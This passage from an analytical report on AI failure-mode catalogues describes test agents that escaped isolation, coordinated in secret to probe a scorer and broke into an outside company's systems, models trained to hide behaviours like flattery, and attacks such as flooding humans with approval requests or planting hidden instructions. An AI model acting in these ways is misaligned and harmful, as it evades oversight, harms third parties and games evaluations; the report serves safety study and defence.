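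"Novel" here means that nobody had observed the failure in generative AI without agents, so a novel entry may still appear on an earlier list. The agent that deletes a database illustrates one of the novel entries, "prioritization leading to user safety issues", but the 2016 and 2019 lists already included the same failure as a side effect. Siva Kumar even worked on both Microsoft lists. Counting novel entries therefore exaggerates how much the older lists missed.

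Bryan and colleagues also deliberately exclude from the 2025 list failures that agents inherit from the underlying model, unless being an agent adds something, and they say that the list is "not exhaustive". A team that replaced the 2019 list with the 2025 one would lose the entries on copying a model and on finding out whose data it was trained on, so using both lists would be safer.

### What a year of attacks added

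In June 2026, Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) added seven entries after a year of red-team work on agents in use. If none of the original 27 disappeared, the list grew by about a quarter in little more than a year. The nearest older entries suggest that the additions are not all new in the same way:

| New entry | Nearest older entry | What changed |
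|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | Tampering with downloaded models (2019) | The attacker changes instructions in ordinary language, not a model |
| Goal hijacking | Agent compromise (2025) | The attacker redirects the agent's goal without taking it over completely |
| Trust escalation between agents | Agent impersonation (2025) | A compromised agent claims permissions that it does not have |
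| Visual attack on agents that use a screen | Perturbation attack (2019) | The image contains instructions |
| Contamination of a session | Memory poisoning (2025) | Early information biases later steps of the same session |
| Abuse of tool protocols | Compromised functions (2025) | The attack depends on how a standard connects tools |
| Disclosure of capabilities | Copying a model (2019) | The agent reveals its tools and safeguards, not the model itself |

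Goal hijacking is mostly a more precise version of an old entry, similar to those Abrecht and colleagues produced by splitting one perception concern into four. Microsoft says that the earlier list did not sufficiently separate taking over an agent from redirecting its goal. Microsoft finds no meaningful precedent for the visual attack in the 2025 list, but the 2019 list had an entry for images that a person and a model interpret differently. The 2025 list apparently lost this useful idea because it specialised in agents.

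Three of the four reasons Microsoft gives for the revision involve new technologies. Open-source agent software spread quickly, many developers adopted a common standard for connecting models to tools (the Model Context Protocol), and agents that operate a computer through its screen went into production. One open-source agent framework, OpenClaw, launched in January 2026, and an audit soon found 512 vulnerabilities in it. Many of them may belong under the same heading, so we cannot infer from that number how many entries a catalogue should have.

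The fourth reason is that, according to Microsoft, the year of attacks confirmed some predictions, contradicted others and revealed failures nobody had anticipated. The announcement does not name the contradicted predictions, although knowing them would help a team using the 2025 list decide which entries to drop.

The failure that the red team exploited most consistently, bypassing human approval of an agent's actions, was already on the 2025 list. One way to do this is to send so many approval requests that the person stops reading them. Hidden instructions, also on that list, remained the most reliable way in. But many of the highest-impact attacks required the disclosure of capabilities, which is one of the new entries. A team that had worked through only the 2025 list would have covered the most common openings but could still have missed this step.

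### Two other lists for agents

OWASP took a different approach. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, present ten risks:

- hijacking of an agent's goal;
- misuse of tools;
- abuse of identity and privileges;
- supply chain vulnerabilities;
- unexpected execution of code;
- poisoning of memory and context;
- insecure communication between agents;
- cascading failures;
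- exploitation of people's trust in agents;
- rogue agents.

According to OWASP (2025), its top ten list of agent risks took more than a year to produce and drew on over 100 contributors. OWASP fixes the list at ten entries however many risks exist, so it can add one only by merging or removing another. The list's length therefore doesn't indicate how many ways agents fail.

Sotiropoulos and colleagues say that the ten risks they list "are not theoretical", but their announcement names a real incident for only six. The other four include insecure communication between agents and cascading failures. So in December 2025, there was less public evidence of failures among several agents than of hidden instructions or poisoned memory.

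The OWASP and Microsoft lists overlap considerably, including on goal hijacking, supply chains and memory. But two leaders of Microsoft's red team sat on OWASP's review board, and Microsoft's 2025 list refers to earlier OWASP work, so we should not treat the shared entries as independent discoveries. The overlap is therefore of little use for estimating what both lists have missed.

Neither agent list replaces a list for language models, and OWASP still maintains one. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the 2026 edition includes "misinformation", which covers made-up facts. Microsoft's 2025 list for agents covers them under "hallucinations". The OWASP edition also ranks "excessive agency" third, so the boundary between OWASP's language-model and agent lists is not very sharp.

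Li and colleagues started from published research instead of incidents. They combined four earlier surveys into ten categories of risk and compared 40 agent-safety benchmarks with them. Their categories fill several gaps in the table. One covers mistakes and side effects in tool use, another memory failures with or without an attacker, and another collusion and cascading failures among agents. The old lists also have no entry for loss of human control, a category that includes agents that resist shutdown or behave safely only while somebody is testing them.

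Direct misuse also has a category, as when a person asks an agent to commit fraud and the agent complies. The attacker in the 2019 list works against the system, but in direct misuse the system does what the user wants and the victim is someone else.

The benchmarks cover these categories broadly, but Li and colleagues find that they often test each risk less deeply than that coverage suggests. Most test outside pressure, such as attacks, and fewer test problems that arise within the agent itself. An agent could therefore have results in many categories even though hardly anyone had checked whether it forgets its own safety instructions.

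They also ran 12 models on four benchmarks, which covered direct misuse, hidden instructions and goal misalignment. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 if every benchmark ranks the models identically and 0 if there is no overall agreement. *W* was 0.10, and unrelated rankings would produce a value at least that high 94 percent of the time. With only four benchmarks, this does not prove that the risks are unrelated, and different scoring methods could explain some of the disagreement. But it gives an engineer no reason to assume that a model that handles one category well will handle the others.

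### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, and moved to contain them.

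METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

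Several parts of this incident fit the older catalogues. The motive resembles reward hacking, since the testers wanted to measure hacking ability and the agents focused on the scoring. That comparison depends on METR's reading of the motive and on treating a test score as a kind of reward. The harm to Hugging Face is a side effect in the sense Amodei and colleagues used in 2016, because an outside company suffered from the agents' pursuit of their own task. They had warned that designers may be unable to list and penalise every such side effect in advance.

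The harm also occurred during a test. The closest problem from 2016 is safe exploration, but it concerns actions that a system takes while it is learning, and this was an evaluation. Siva Kumar and colleagues left safe exploration and one other 2016 problem out of their 2019 list, so an engineer with only that list would have found no entry about a system doing damage before its release.

The older catalogues have no entry for the coordination. If failures that need different remedies are different failure modes, it deserves its own entry, even though it could be described as merely the way each agent hacked its reward. A better-designed scorer might remove the motive for reward hacking, while a stronger barrier between the agents would stop them from sharing what they found. A limit on what each agent may do alone is also much weaker if 700 of them can divide up the work.

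The newer lists did better, though not equally well. In May, two months before the attack, Li and colleagues had described agents that coordinate to get around limits on each individual agent. Bryan and colleagues had an entry called "insufficient isolation", which covers the safeguard that failed but not what the agents did afterwards. The seven entries that Microsoft added in June, five weeks before the attack, mostly concern an outside attacker or an agent that one has compromised, and none describes agents that start to cooperate on their own. A year of attacking agents may reveal less about what they do when left alone than about how people attack them.

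### Did the old categories hold?

The old lists arguably failed. An engineer who had completed a worksheet covering every entry from 2019, then reused it for an email agent, would have found no row for lost instructions or for failures among agents. The row for perturbations would have led the engineer to test altered characters in the user's query, but not instructions planted in an email. A finished worksheet is therefore best treated as a minimum, and some of the budget should go to monitoring the system in use and limiting what it can do, whatever the worksheet contains.

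On the other reading, the old categories still applied and only the instances were new, much as electric scooters were a new instance of distributional shift. The engineer's mistake would then have been to file the list away after one use, when each entry could have been a question to ask about every new product. Asking "What does the objective ignore?" might have helped the engineer anticipate the deleted database, and asking "How could the system get a good rating without helping?" might have helped them anticipate the flattery.

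A weakness of the second reading is that a failure is easy to match to an entry once we know about it. A fairer test is whether someone in 2019, given only a description of the new product, could have used the entry to think of the failure. Flattery and the deleted database seem to pass. The three stretched cases are doubtful, and the four without an entry fail. So the first reading is right about agents working together and instructions that get lost, while the second is right about badly chosen goals.

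The entries for reward hacking and side effects lasted, and both describe a gap between what people want and what they specify, which can occur with any technology. Many of the attack entries describe a route, such as the query, the training data or a downloaded model, and new products bring new routes. A broader entry, "an attacker controls something that the system reads", would have covered hidden instructions, planted memories and altered tool descriptions. It would still have been specific enough to make readers ask who can write to each thing the system reads. That wording has the benefit of hindsight, and it would not have helped with the four failures that don't need an old route or don't need an attacker.

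The age of the list matters much less to an engineer whose product stayed the same. Fog, noise and physical objects that fool a model are still worth testing on a pedestrian detector. An engineer whose company gave its system a memory, tools or other agents to work with should have started a new analysis. Microsoft expects further entries as agents gain longer-lasting memory, create other agents and interact with the physical world.

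A rule to repeat the analysis whenever the system gains a new ability would have caught many of the gaps in the table. It might not have caught the July break-in, because OpenAI had not intended its test agents to collaborate and might not have counted collaboration as one of their abilities.

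## Automated searches for failures nobody has listed

Engineers can also use software to search for inputs on which a model does badly, and people then check whether the list covers the failures it finds. This resembles the test with incident records, except that the failures happen before release and don't need to have harmed anyone.

### How to find a slice

A slice is a group of inputs with a common feature on which a model does worse than on average. Suppose a pedestrian detector finds 95 percent of the people in 10,000 labelled images, each of which shows one person:

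| Images | Number | People missed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People under umbrellas | 500 | 200 | 60% |
| Everyone else | 9,500 | 300 | 97% |
| All | 10,000 | 500 | 95% |

People under umbrellas appear in one image in 20 but account for two fifths of the misses. If the labels say only "pedestrian", nobody can calculate the first row. Slice discovery tries to find it in five steps:

1. Run the detector on all the images and compare its outputs with the labels, which gives 500 misses.
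2. Embed the images. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images get similar numbers.
3. Cluster the images so that the misses are concentrated in some of the groups. One group might contain 150 images, 120 of them misses.
4. Describe what the images in that group have in common, such as "people under umbrellas".
5. Collect new images that fit the description and run the detector on them. If it finds only about 60 percent of the people, the slice is real.

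The last step is necessary because the algorithm selects groups for their errors, so a group can exaggerate a weakness or suggest one that doesn't exist. The detector found only 20 percent of the people in the group of 150, although it finds 60 percent of people under umbrellas. If 1,000 of the images show people with dogs and the detector finds 97 percent of them, the algorithm could put the 30 misses in one group. "People with dogs" would describe that group perfectly, even though the detector does better than average on such people.

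### Spotlight and Domino

In an early version of this method, d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, took the numbers from the last hidden layer of the model under test. Their program places a "spotlight" over part of this space and gives each input *i* a weight

*k*ᵢ = max(1 − *τ*‖*x*ᵢ − *μ*‖², 0)

where *x*ᵢ is the input's position, *μ* is the centre of the spotlight and *τ* sets how narrow it is. The program looks for the *μ* and *τ* that make the weighted average error as large as possible, while keeping the sum of the weights above a minimum. Without the minimum, the spotlight could shrink to the single worst input.

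For a model that predicts gender from photographs of faces, the spotlights picked out faces in profile, young children and black faces in poor light. For a model that rates product reviews, one spotlight picked out reviews in Spanish, which the model classified as negative because it was trained only on English. The program had no labels for any of these groups.

The minimum spotlight size makes rare failures harder to find. d'Eon and colleagues set it at 2 percent of the data for images, or roughly 200 images in the example above, because people could see no pattern in the smallest spotlights. If the data included ten riders of electric scooters and the detector missed all ten, they would share the spotlight with about 190 other images. The detector would have missed only about a tenth of the people in that spotlight, compared with 40 percent for the umbrellas.

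In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) used embeddings that place images and phrases in the same space, so that a program can name a group of images by choosing the nearest phrase. They tested the method in 1,235 settings made from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, each with a known group of examples on which the model did poorly. For example, a model may learn to recognise a collapsed lung by the chest drain used to treat it, and then miss patients who have no drain yet.

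Domino identified 36 percent of the slices, while earlier methods identified at most 23 percent. For photographs, its top-ranked phrase correctly named 35 to 41 percent of slices, depending on why the model performed poorly on them.

The slices came from categories already labelled in the data, so the test covered only weaknesses that somebody could name. The phrases also come from a prepared list, itself a small catalogue. If that list lacks "electric scooter", the program might group the riders together but could not name them. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that Domino will not catch every failure mode and that such tools could give people "a false sense of security".

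### Planting blind spots

To measure what these methods miss, researchers need models whose weaknesses they know completely. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, generated simple pictures of shapes and trained networks to say whether a picture contained a square. They deliberately mislabelled every training picture that had a certain combination of features. As a result, the networks got almost all such pictures wrong and almost all the others right.

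Plumb and colleagues made 100 settings of this kind, with one to three blind spots each, and let every method return up to ten groups of pictures. A group belonged to a blind spot if at least 80 percent of its pictures came from that blind spot. They counted a blind spot as recovered if the groups belonging to it covered at least 80 percent of its pictures. They then repeated the test in 65 settings with ordinary photographs, lowering both thresholds to 50 percent because the task was harder.

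| Method | Recovered, generated pictures | Recovered, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |

PlaneSpot, which Plumb and colleagues designed themselves, reduces the embedding to two dimensions before clustering. Even PlaneSpot missed more than half of the blind spots in photographs. The ranking of Spotlight and Domino also reversed between the two kinds of data, so a team can't assume that the best tool for one kind will be the best for its own.

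Every method found a smaller share of a network's blind spots when there were more of them, partly because the methods merged several blind spots into one group. Earlier tests had mostly planted only one. Most of the methods were also worse at finding narrower blind spots, such as "elephants with people", than broader ones, such as "zebras". A catalogue is most likely to lack narrow, rare conditions, so the average recovery rate probably overstates the chance of finding a missing entry.

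It is an open question, as Plumb and colleagues acknowledge, whether blind spots that come from wrong labels resemble those that arise naturally.

### What people see in a group of pictures

The same four researchers then studied the last two steps, description and testing, in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023). They showed groups of 20 photographs to 15 computer science students, who described where they thought an object detector failed. Each group came from Domino, PlaneSpot or a random selection of the detector's errors. The researchers then looked for other photographs that fitted each description. They counted a description as correct if the detector's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than its accuracy for that kind of object.

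Of the 136 descriptions that could be checked, 51 percent were correct. The share was 73 percent for Domino's groups, 49 percent for PlaneSpot's and 35 percent for random errors, and only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. PlaneSpot had been better than Domino at recovering planted blind spots in photographs, but people described Domino's groups correctly more often.

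Descriptions that fitted most of a group's photographs were no more reliable than descriptions in general. Those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for all the descriptions of groups from the two algorithms. People also disagreed about what the groups showed. Three students looked at each group, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the groups that the algorithms produced.

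Johnson and colleagues collected 180 descriptions but left out 44 because they could not find 15 photographs to match each one. Some of those 44 may describe rare circumstances, which a team with an incomplete list would particularly want to check.

### Searching beyond the test data

All of these methods search images that a team already has. In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) instead let people search five billion images from the web. A user types "stop sign" and marks a few results as passes or failures, and the program fetches more images like the failures. A language model suggests further topics, such as conditions that would make a stop sign hard to see.

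Forty people tested commercial and research models in sessions of 15 to 20 minutes. They found nearly twice as many failures with a tool that adapted to earlier failures as with a version that did not. The failures included Google's object detector missing stop signs and bicycles partly covered by snow. In a separate comparison, the groups that users found had failure rates two to three times as high as those found by Domino, an automated method. But only 12 of the 40 people found more than one weak group in a session, so a short search by one person is unlikely to be thorough.

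In *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023) searched for failures without using labels. Many image generators rely on CLIP, a network that turns captions into numbers. If CLIP gives "a shelf with a few books" and "a shelf with many books" almost the same numbers, the generator will draw much the same picture for both, and at least one picture must be wrong. Their program looked for such pairs in two collections of captions, and the language model GPT-4 grouped the pairs into 14 systematic failures, such as ignoring the word "not". Some were known from earlier tests and others were new. When the program wrote new pairs from descriptions of these 14 failures, image generators got 80 percent of them wrong, compared with 20.5 percent for a baseline.

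When Tong and colleagues asked the language models for likely failures without supplying any pairs from the search, the models named only two of the 14. The failures found also depended on which captions were searched. CLIP's confusion of events at different times showed up in only one collection, and its confusion of numbers showed up only in the other. A team that searched just one collection would have missed at least one failure, with no sign that anything was missing.

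### Programs that write their own tests

More recent programs generate the test cases themselves, often for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. *Differences That Matter* (2025) trained a model to write such tests and reports that 91.1 percent of the model's attempts exposed an error, compared with 21.4 percent without the training. That makes the search much more efficient, but a program could get a similar score by exposing one weakness thousands of times.

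The number of different weaknesses matters more for a catalogue. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026), a trained questioner found 126 failures, compared with 109 for the best alternative. The questioner also tested 11 skills that none of the alternatives explored. Some skills appeared only late in training, after the questioner had exploited the model's basic weaknesses, so a team that stopped early would have missed them.

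Some searches start from a list of their own. *FuzzingRL* (2026) organises its tests around 24 commonly tested abilities, so it would find a weakness in another ability only by luck. *GH-ESD* (2025) has a language model propose where an image model might fail and then checks the proposals statistically, so the search depends on what the language model can propose.

A starting list of suspected failures does less harm if the search program can abandon it. *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026) began with a list of suspected weaknesses in a small vision-language model and revised it after each round of tests. It spread a fixed 35 percent of its sampling evenly across the image sources and directed the rest to sources where it had already found many failures. The program eventually rewrote every item on the original list. It also found failures in categories the original list had not covered, including refusals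 to answer and nonsensical arithmetic.

Programs can also test combinations of deviations, which a worksheet with one deviation per cell leaves out. Duan, Lin and Yang (2026), in *VLTest*, altered the image and the wording of the question, first separately and then together. In eight models, they found failures that occurred only when both had changed. Such failures need careful checking because either change alone may be the cause. Their checks rejected 22.5 percent of the apparent joint failures.

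### Auditing agents

An auditing agent is a language model that questions another model to find out what is wrong with it. To test such agents, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026, *AuditBench*) trained 56 versions of a language model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit to it. The behaviours included flattering users and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent talked to each model and then made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

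The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs using only ordinary conversation. Adding the best tool, in which another model writes many openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0 percent. On the hardest type of model to audit, the success rate averaged 22.2 percent across tools. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so a stronger one might do better.

One of the 56 models became increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Some agents had summaries of test conversations that described this directly, but they mistook it for sycophancy and failed to identify it. Agents can miss a new kind of failure by assigning it to a category they already know, as can people who sort incidents using a list.

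The summaries, which came from an auditing tool called Petri, also changed where the agents looked. Agents given the summaries identified a model's excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37, down from 60. Petri's standard instructions mostly concern sabotage, and many agents followed up its suggestions instead of exploring. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) likewise concludes that what an automated auditor brings out can depend on the material it receives.

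The highest rate of finding planted flaws so far comes from medicine. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained models to predict how stroke patients would fare and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. The flaw was a group of patients whose risk the model underestimated, a risk factor with its effect reversed, or a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary point. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, could see only the predictions, but it found the flaw in all three runs for 23 of the 24 models (96 percent). It missed only the smallest reversed effect.

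However, the prompt had named the three kinds of problem, so Astra had to locate flaws of a known kind, which is easier than thinking of a new kind. A script written to look for those three kinds found all 24. Liu and Yang say that their study does not show what a language model finds when it isn't told what kind of flaw to look for. *Distill to Detect* (2026) gives its auditors a similar hint, telling them to look for a preference but not what the preference is for.

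Astra also raised many false or trivial alarms. Of its 1,089 checkable reports, 60 percent failed the check that Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of these described real but small irregularities, though 15 percent of all the checkable reports described problems that the researchers could not find in the model. An auditor's report of an unlisted failure is therefore evidence that a list is incomplete only after somebody has reproduced the failure.

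### When a search finds nothing

As with incidents, one confirmed failure with no entry is enough to refute a claim of completeness. An empty search is much weaker evidence in the list's favour. How weak depends on the recovery rate *r*, the chance that the search would have found an unlisted failure if there was one. If *p* is the probability of such a failure before the search, then Bayes' theorem gives the probability after an empty search as

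*p*(1 − *r*) / (*p*(1 − *r*) + 1 − *p*)

Suppose an engineer starts out 90 percent sure that a model has one unlisted failure, and that careful checking removes every false alarm. These are the results with the recovery rates from the tests above:

| Search | Recovery rate | Probability after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| AuditBench, hardest type of model | 22% | 88% |
| Domino, 1,235 settings | 36% | 85% |
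| PlaneSpot, photographs | 48% | 82% |
| AuditBench, best tool | 58% | 79% |
| GPT-6 Astra, three announced kinds of flaw | 96% | 26% |

Only the last search would change the engineer's mind, and it applies only to the three announced kinds. A search that finds nothing is stronger evidence against many unlisted failures than against a few. If there were five and PlaneSpot had an independent 48 percent chance of finding each, it would miss all five only 4 percent of the time. But the chances are not independent if all five share a property that PlaneSpot handles badly.

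Repeating a search may not help either. Astra's three runs gave the same result on each of the 24 flawed models, so three runs that found nothing would have been little more informative than one. Results vary more between people. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 people tried to make AI systems fail, both with and without an AI assistant. The assistant raised the average success rate from 4.0 to 14.2 percent of attempts, but 35 people never succeeded with or without it. A company that had hired one of those 35 might have concluded that its system was sound.

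The recovery rates are uncertain because training may fail to plant the intended fault. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models and found that only seven clearly showed their intended behaviour. An auditor that finds nothing in one of the other six may be right. Models also have natural quirks, and AuditBench gives no credit to an auditor that finds one of these instead of the planted behaviour.

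Three things limit every slice search, whatever its score on planted faults:

- **Its data.** If no image contains an electric scooter, no group of scooters can form.
- **Its embedding.** If two kinds of image get nearly the same numbers, clustering can't separate them. Domino uses CLIP to name slices in photographs, and CLIP confuses "few" with "many", so Domino could easily give a slice of crowded crossings the wrong name.
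- **Its definition of error.** If the people who labelled the images classed scooter riders as pedestrians, a detector that does the same makes no errors on them. The riders would never show up as a weak slice, even if the car then misjudged their speed.

*Hodoscope* (2026) tries to remove the third limit for AI agents. It finds patterns in what agents do and leaves a person to decide whether any of those patterns are misbehaviour, so nobody has to define misbehaviour in advance. The person still has to recognise a problem when they see it.

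Nor can these searches support an estimate of the missing mass, since they choose their inputs in order to cause failures.

### New failures or new circumstances

Most of the discoveries are new conditions that trigger known failure modes. This is almost inevitable in slice discovery, because someone defines what counts as an error before the search starts. If an error means a missed object, every slice is a circumstance in which the detector misses objects. Any sensible list of failures for a self-driving car would include "misses a stop sign" but might omit "misses a stop sign partly covered by snow", which is more useful because the team can use it to decide which images to collect.

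CLIP's failures are of another type. Ignoring the word "not" is a functional insufficiency, a limit of the technology that can spoil pictures of anything, rather than a circumstance or a particular wrong picture.

Programs that judge answers more freely can find new kinds of wrong output. In *VisionPsy-Nano*, the refusals, bad arithmetic and made-up facts were all new to the starting list, but published catalogues already contained made-up facts. None of the searches described here clearly found a broad category that the literature lacked. The tests with planted faults cannot show whether a search could find one, because people had to think of every fault before planting it.

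These searches therefore weaken claims that a list of triggering conditions is complete much more than they weaken similar claims about broad categories. Several new conditions may still share one entry if the same remedy fixes them all. Gao and colleagues retrained an image classifier on the failures their users had found. Its accuracy rose from 72.6 to 91.2 percent on new images from the same groups, and from 78.0 to 84.0 percent on five other data sets. But Plumb and colleagues cite studies in which fixing one blind spot often made others worse, so developers would need to search again after each repair.

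## Why adversaries keep security lists open

Deliberate attacks give a system's developers another reason to search again after each repair, because the attacker can respond to the repair. An attacker who learns that a company has dealt with one kind of attack can try another, whereas a hazard such as fog doesn't change because engineers have listed it. This matters most for completeness in the statistical sense, because when there is an attacker, the chance that the next failure is unlisted depends partly on the list itself.

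### The argument, premise by premise

The case against a complete security list rests on five premises:

1. Attackers can find out what is on the list.
2. Defenders mostly protect their systems against what is on the list.
3. Attackers can look for something that the list omits.
4. They gain by finding it.
5. There is always something left to find.

If all five are true, new failures will tend to come from outside the list, and adding them to the list will not change that.

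The first premise is true of public catalogues. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains a catalogue of attacks on AI systems called ATLAS, which anyone can read online. A company could keep its own list secret, but attackers could still learn something about it by seeing which of their attacks failed.

Evidence for the second comes from ordinary software. Spring and colleagues explain that when US government rules require agencies to patch all "known" vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean listed in the National Vulnerability Database. That database accepts only flaws with an identifier from a public register called CVE. Commercial scanning software also tends to rely on the register, looking up a product's version there. Some relevant flaws, such as wrongly set file permissions, often don't get an identifier, so an agency can satisfy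 the rule and still be open to them.

Attackers can gain a lot. MITRE (2023) cites an attack on a facial recognition system used by a foreign tax authority that caused over $77 million in losses. Attackers also have the easier task, since they need only one gap while defenders have to close them all.

Attackers don't always need an unlisted weakness. Hidden instructions were the most reliable way to attack Microsoft's agents, and Microsoft's list already included them. Attackers usually use the easiest method that works, so they turn to unlisted weaknesses only to the extent that defenders have dealt with the listed ones.

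The fifth premise does not follow from the others. If a system had 50 weaknesses and every repair was permanent, attackers would eventually run out. The argument therefore holds only if the supply of weaknesses is very large or the system keeps changing.

### A gap of one percent

Suppose a program screens requests to a bank's chatbot. Testers send it forbidden requests chosen at random from a large collection, and it blocks 99 percent of them. The other 1 percent are all of one kind that is missing from the bank's list, and the program blocks no requests of that kind.

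| | Random forbidden requests | Requests from an attacker who knows the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| In the gap | About 10 | 1,000 |
| Failure rate | About 1% | 100% |

The same program can have different failure rates in testing and under attack. If *G* is the set of requests in the gap and *q* is the probability distribution from which requests come, the failure rate is *q*(*G*). Random testing estimates this rate for the testers' own *q*. An attacker chooses a different *q*, and if they can find even one request in *G*, they can make *q*(*G*) equal to 1 by sending only that request.

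Shrinking the gap makes it harder to find, though perhaps not by enough. An attacker who tries requests at random needs 100 attempts on average to hit a gap of 1 percent. A gap of one in a million takes a million attempts on average, which a program making ten a second would complete in about 28 hours. If the bank blocked each account after ten failed attempts, the attacker would need about 100,000 accounts.

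Estimates of unseen failures can also be wrong. The Good-Turing estimate assumes that failures keep coming from the same distribution, but an attacker who has found something that works will repeat it. If the bank's log contains 1,000 successful attacks, all through the same gap, no kind of attack appears exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next one will be of a new kind is zero. But once the bank closes that gap, every further successful attack will be of a kind not in the log.

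### Defences that other researchers broke

People's responses to published defences are best documented for manipulated inputs, such as photographs altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. Three reviews tested other researchers' published defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed by someone who knows how the defence works: *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017), *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020).

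| Review | Defences tested | Broken | Partly broken | Held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Athalye and colleagues | 9 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Tramèr and colleagues | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |

Only two of the 32 defences did as well as their makers had reported. Even those two classified fewer than half of the manipulated images correctly, so "held" means that the published claim was accurate, not that the model was safe. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported a similar pattern for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12 defences they tested.

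The 2020 result is the most informative because the need for adaptive attacks was well known by then, and the makers of all 13 defences had tried to use them in their own tests. They were evidently worse than other people at attacking their own work, which is also a reason to distrust a list of attacks that a system's developers wrote alone.

The 32 defences are not a random sample of all defences, and Nicholas Carlini took part in all three reviews. A defence can also fall short of its makers' claims and still make attacks harder. The attackers were researchers with plenty of time who had read a full description of each defence, and criminals often know less. But the record supports the fifth premise, at least for manipulated inputs, because researchers were still finding successful attacks after several years of published repairs.

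Microsoft's 2019 list of deliberate attacks already had an entry for perturbing an input, and all the attacks that broke these defences fit it, so they don't show that the broad categories were incomplete. The makers of each defence lacked the particular technique that would break it.

### How NIST and MITRE describe their own lists

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Its index has 23 numbered entries. Fifteen apply to predictive AI, which sorts inputs or forecasts values, and 13 apply to generative AI, including five that apply to both. Three of the 23 entries cover model poisoning, in which the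 attacker tampers with the model itself, so the total is a poor measure of how many different attacks there are.

In NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), Vassilev and colleagues describe their terms and definitions as a starting point and "not intended to be exhaustive". They cover the most widely studied and currently effective attacks, chosen from a literature that includes more than 11,354 papers dated since 2021. They leave out failures that involve no attacker and conventional attacks on the computers that run a model. They also warn that many of the mitigations they describe may fail against new techniques. NIST intends to update the taxonomy.

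MITRE's fact sheet calls ATLAS a "living knowledge base" of real attacks and realistic demonstrations, and it makes no claim to completeness. In September 2025, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), ATLAS began to grade each technique by the evidence for it:

- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in a research setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in an exercise against a realistic system.
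- **Realized:** an attacker has used it in a real incident.

All three grades require that somebody has already made the technique work. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) similarly criticizes ATLAS for relying on documented attacks instead of looking ahead, and finds gaps in its coverage of systems of agents and of attacks that combine text with images or sound. Cisco was presenting its own framework, so it had an interest in finding gaps, but its point about documented attacks seems right. Relying on documented cases is a bigger problem for attacks than for accidents, because an attacker whose technique works has good reason not to document it. Krawczyk and colleagues also warn that recorded attacks on AI are only some of those that happen.

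MITRE's main response has been to revise the list more often. It published 18 dated updates between June 2021 and October 2025, about one every three months. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that ATLAS has since moved to monthly releases and a faster process for analysing new incidents. One project with 16 companies, including Microsoft and several banks, added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. The *MITRE ATLAS* page from CyberDefenders, a security training company, advises citing a release instead of a fixed number of techniques. An engineer who uses ATLAS as a checklist should also cite the release, since a worksheet that covered every technique in September 2025 would have lacked many of those listed two months later.

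This growth is weaker evidence for the adversary argument than it may seem. The September 2025 update added 15 techniques and sub-techniques, nearly all about AI agents or the data sources connected to language models. So these additions reflect new products at least as much as attackers looking for gaps in the old list. More contributors also produce more entries, whatever attackers are doing.

### Fixing what the attacker can do

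One reply is that a security list can be complete relative to a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, wants and can reach. HAZOP offers the same kind of completeness relative to a model of the system.

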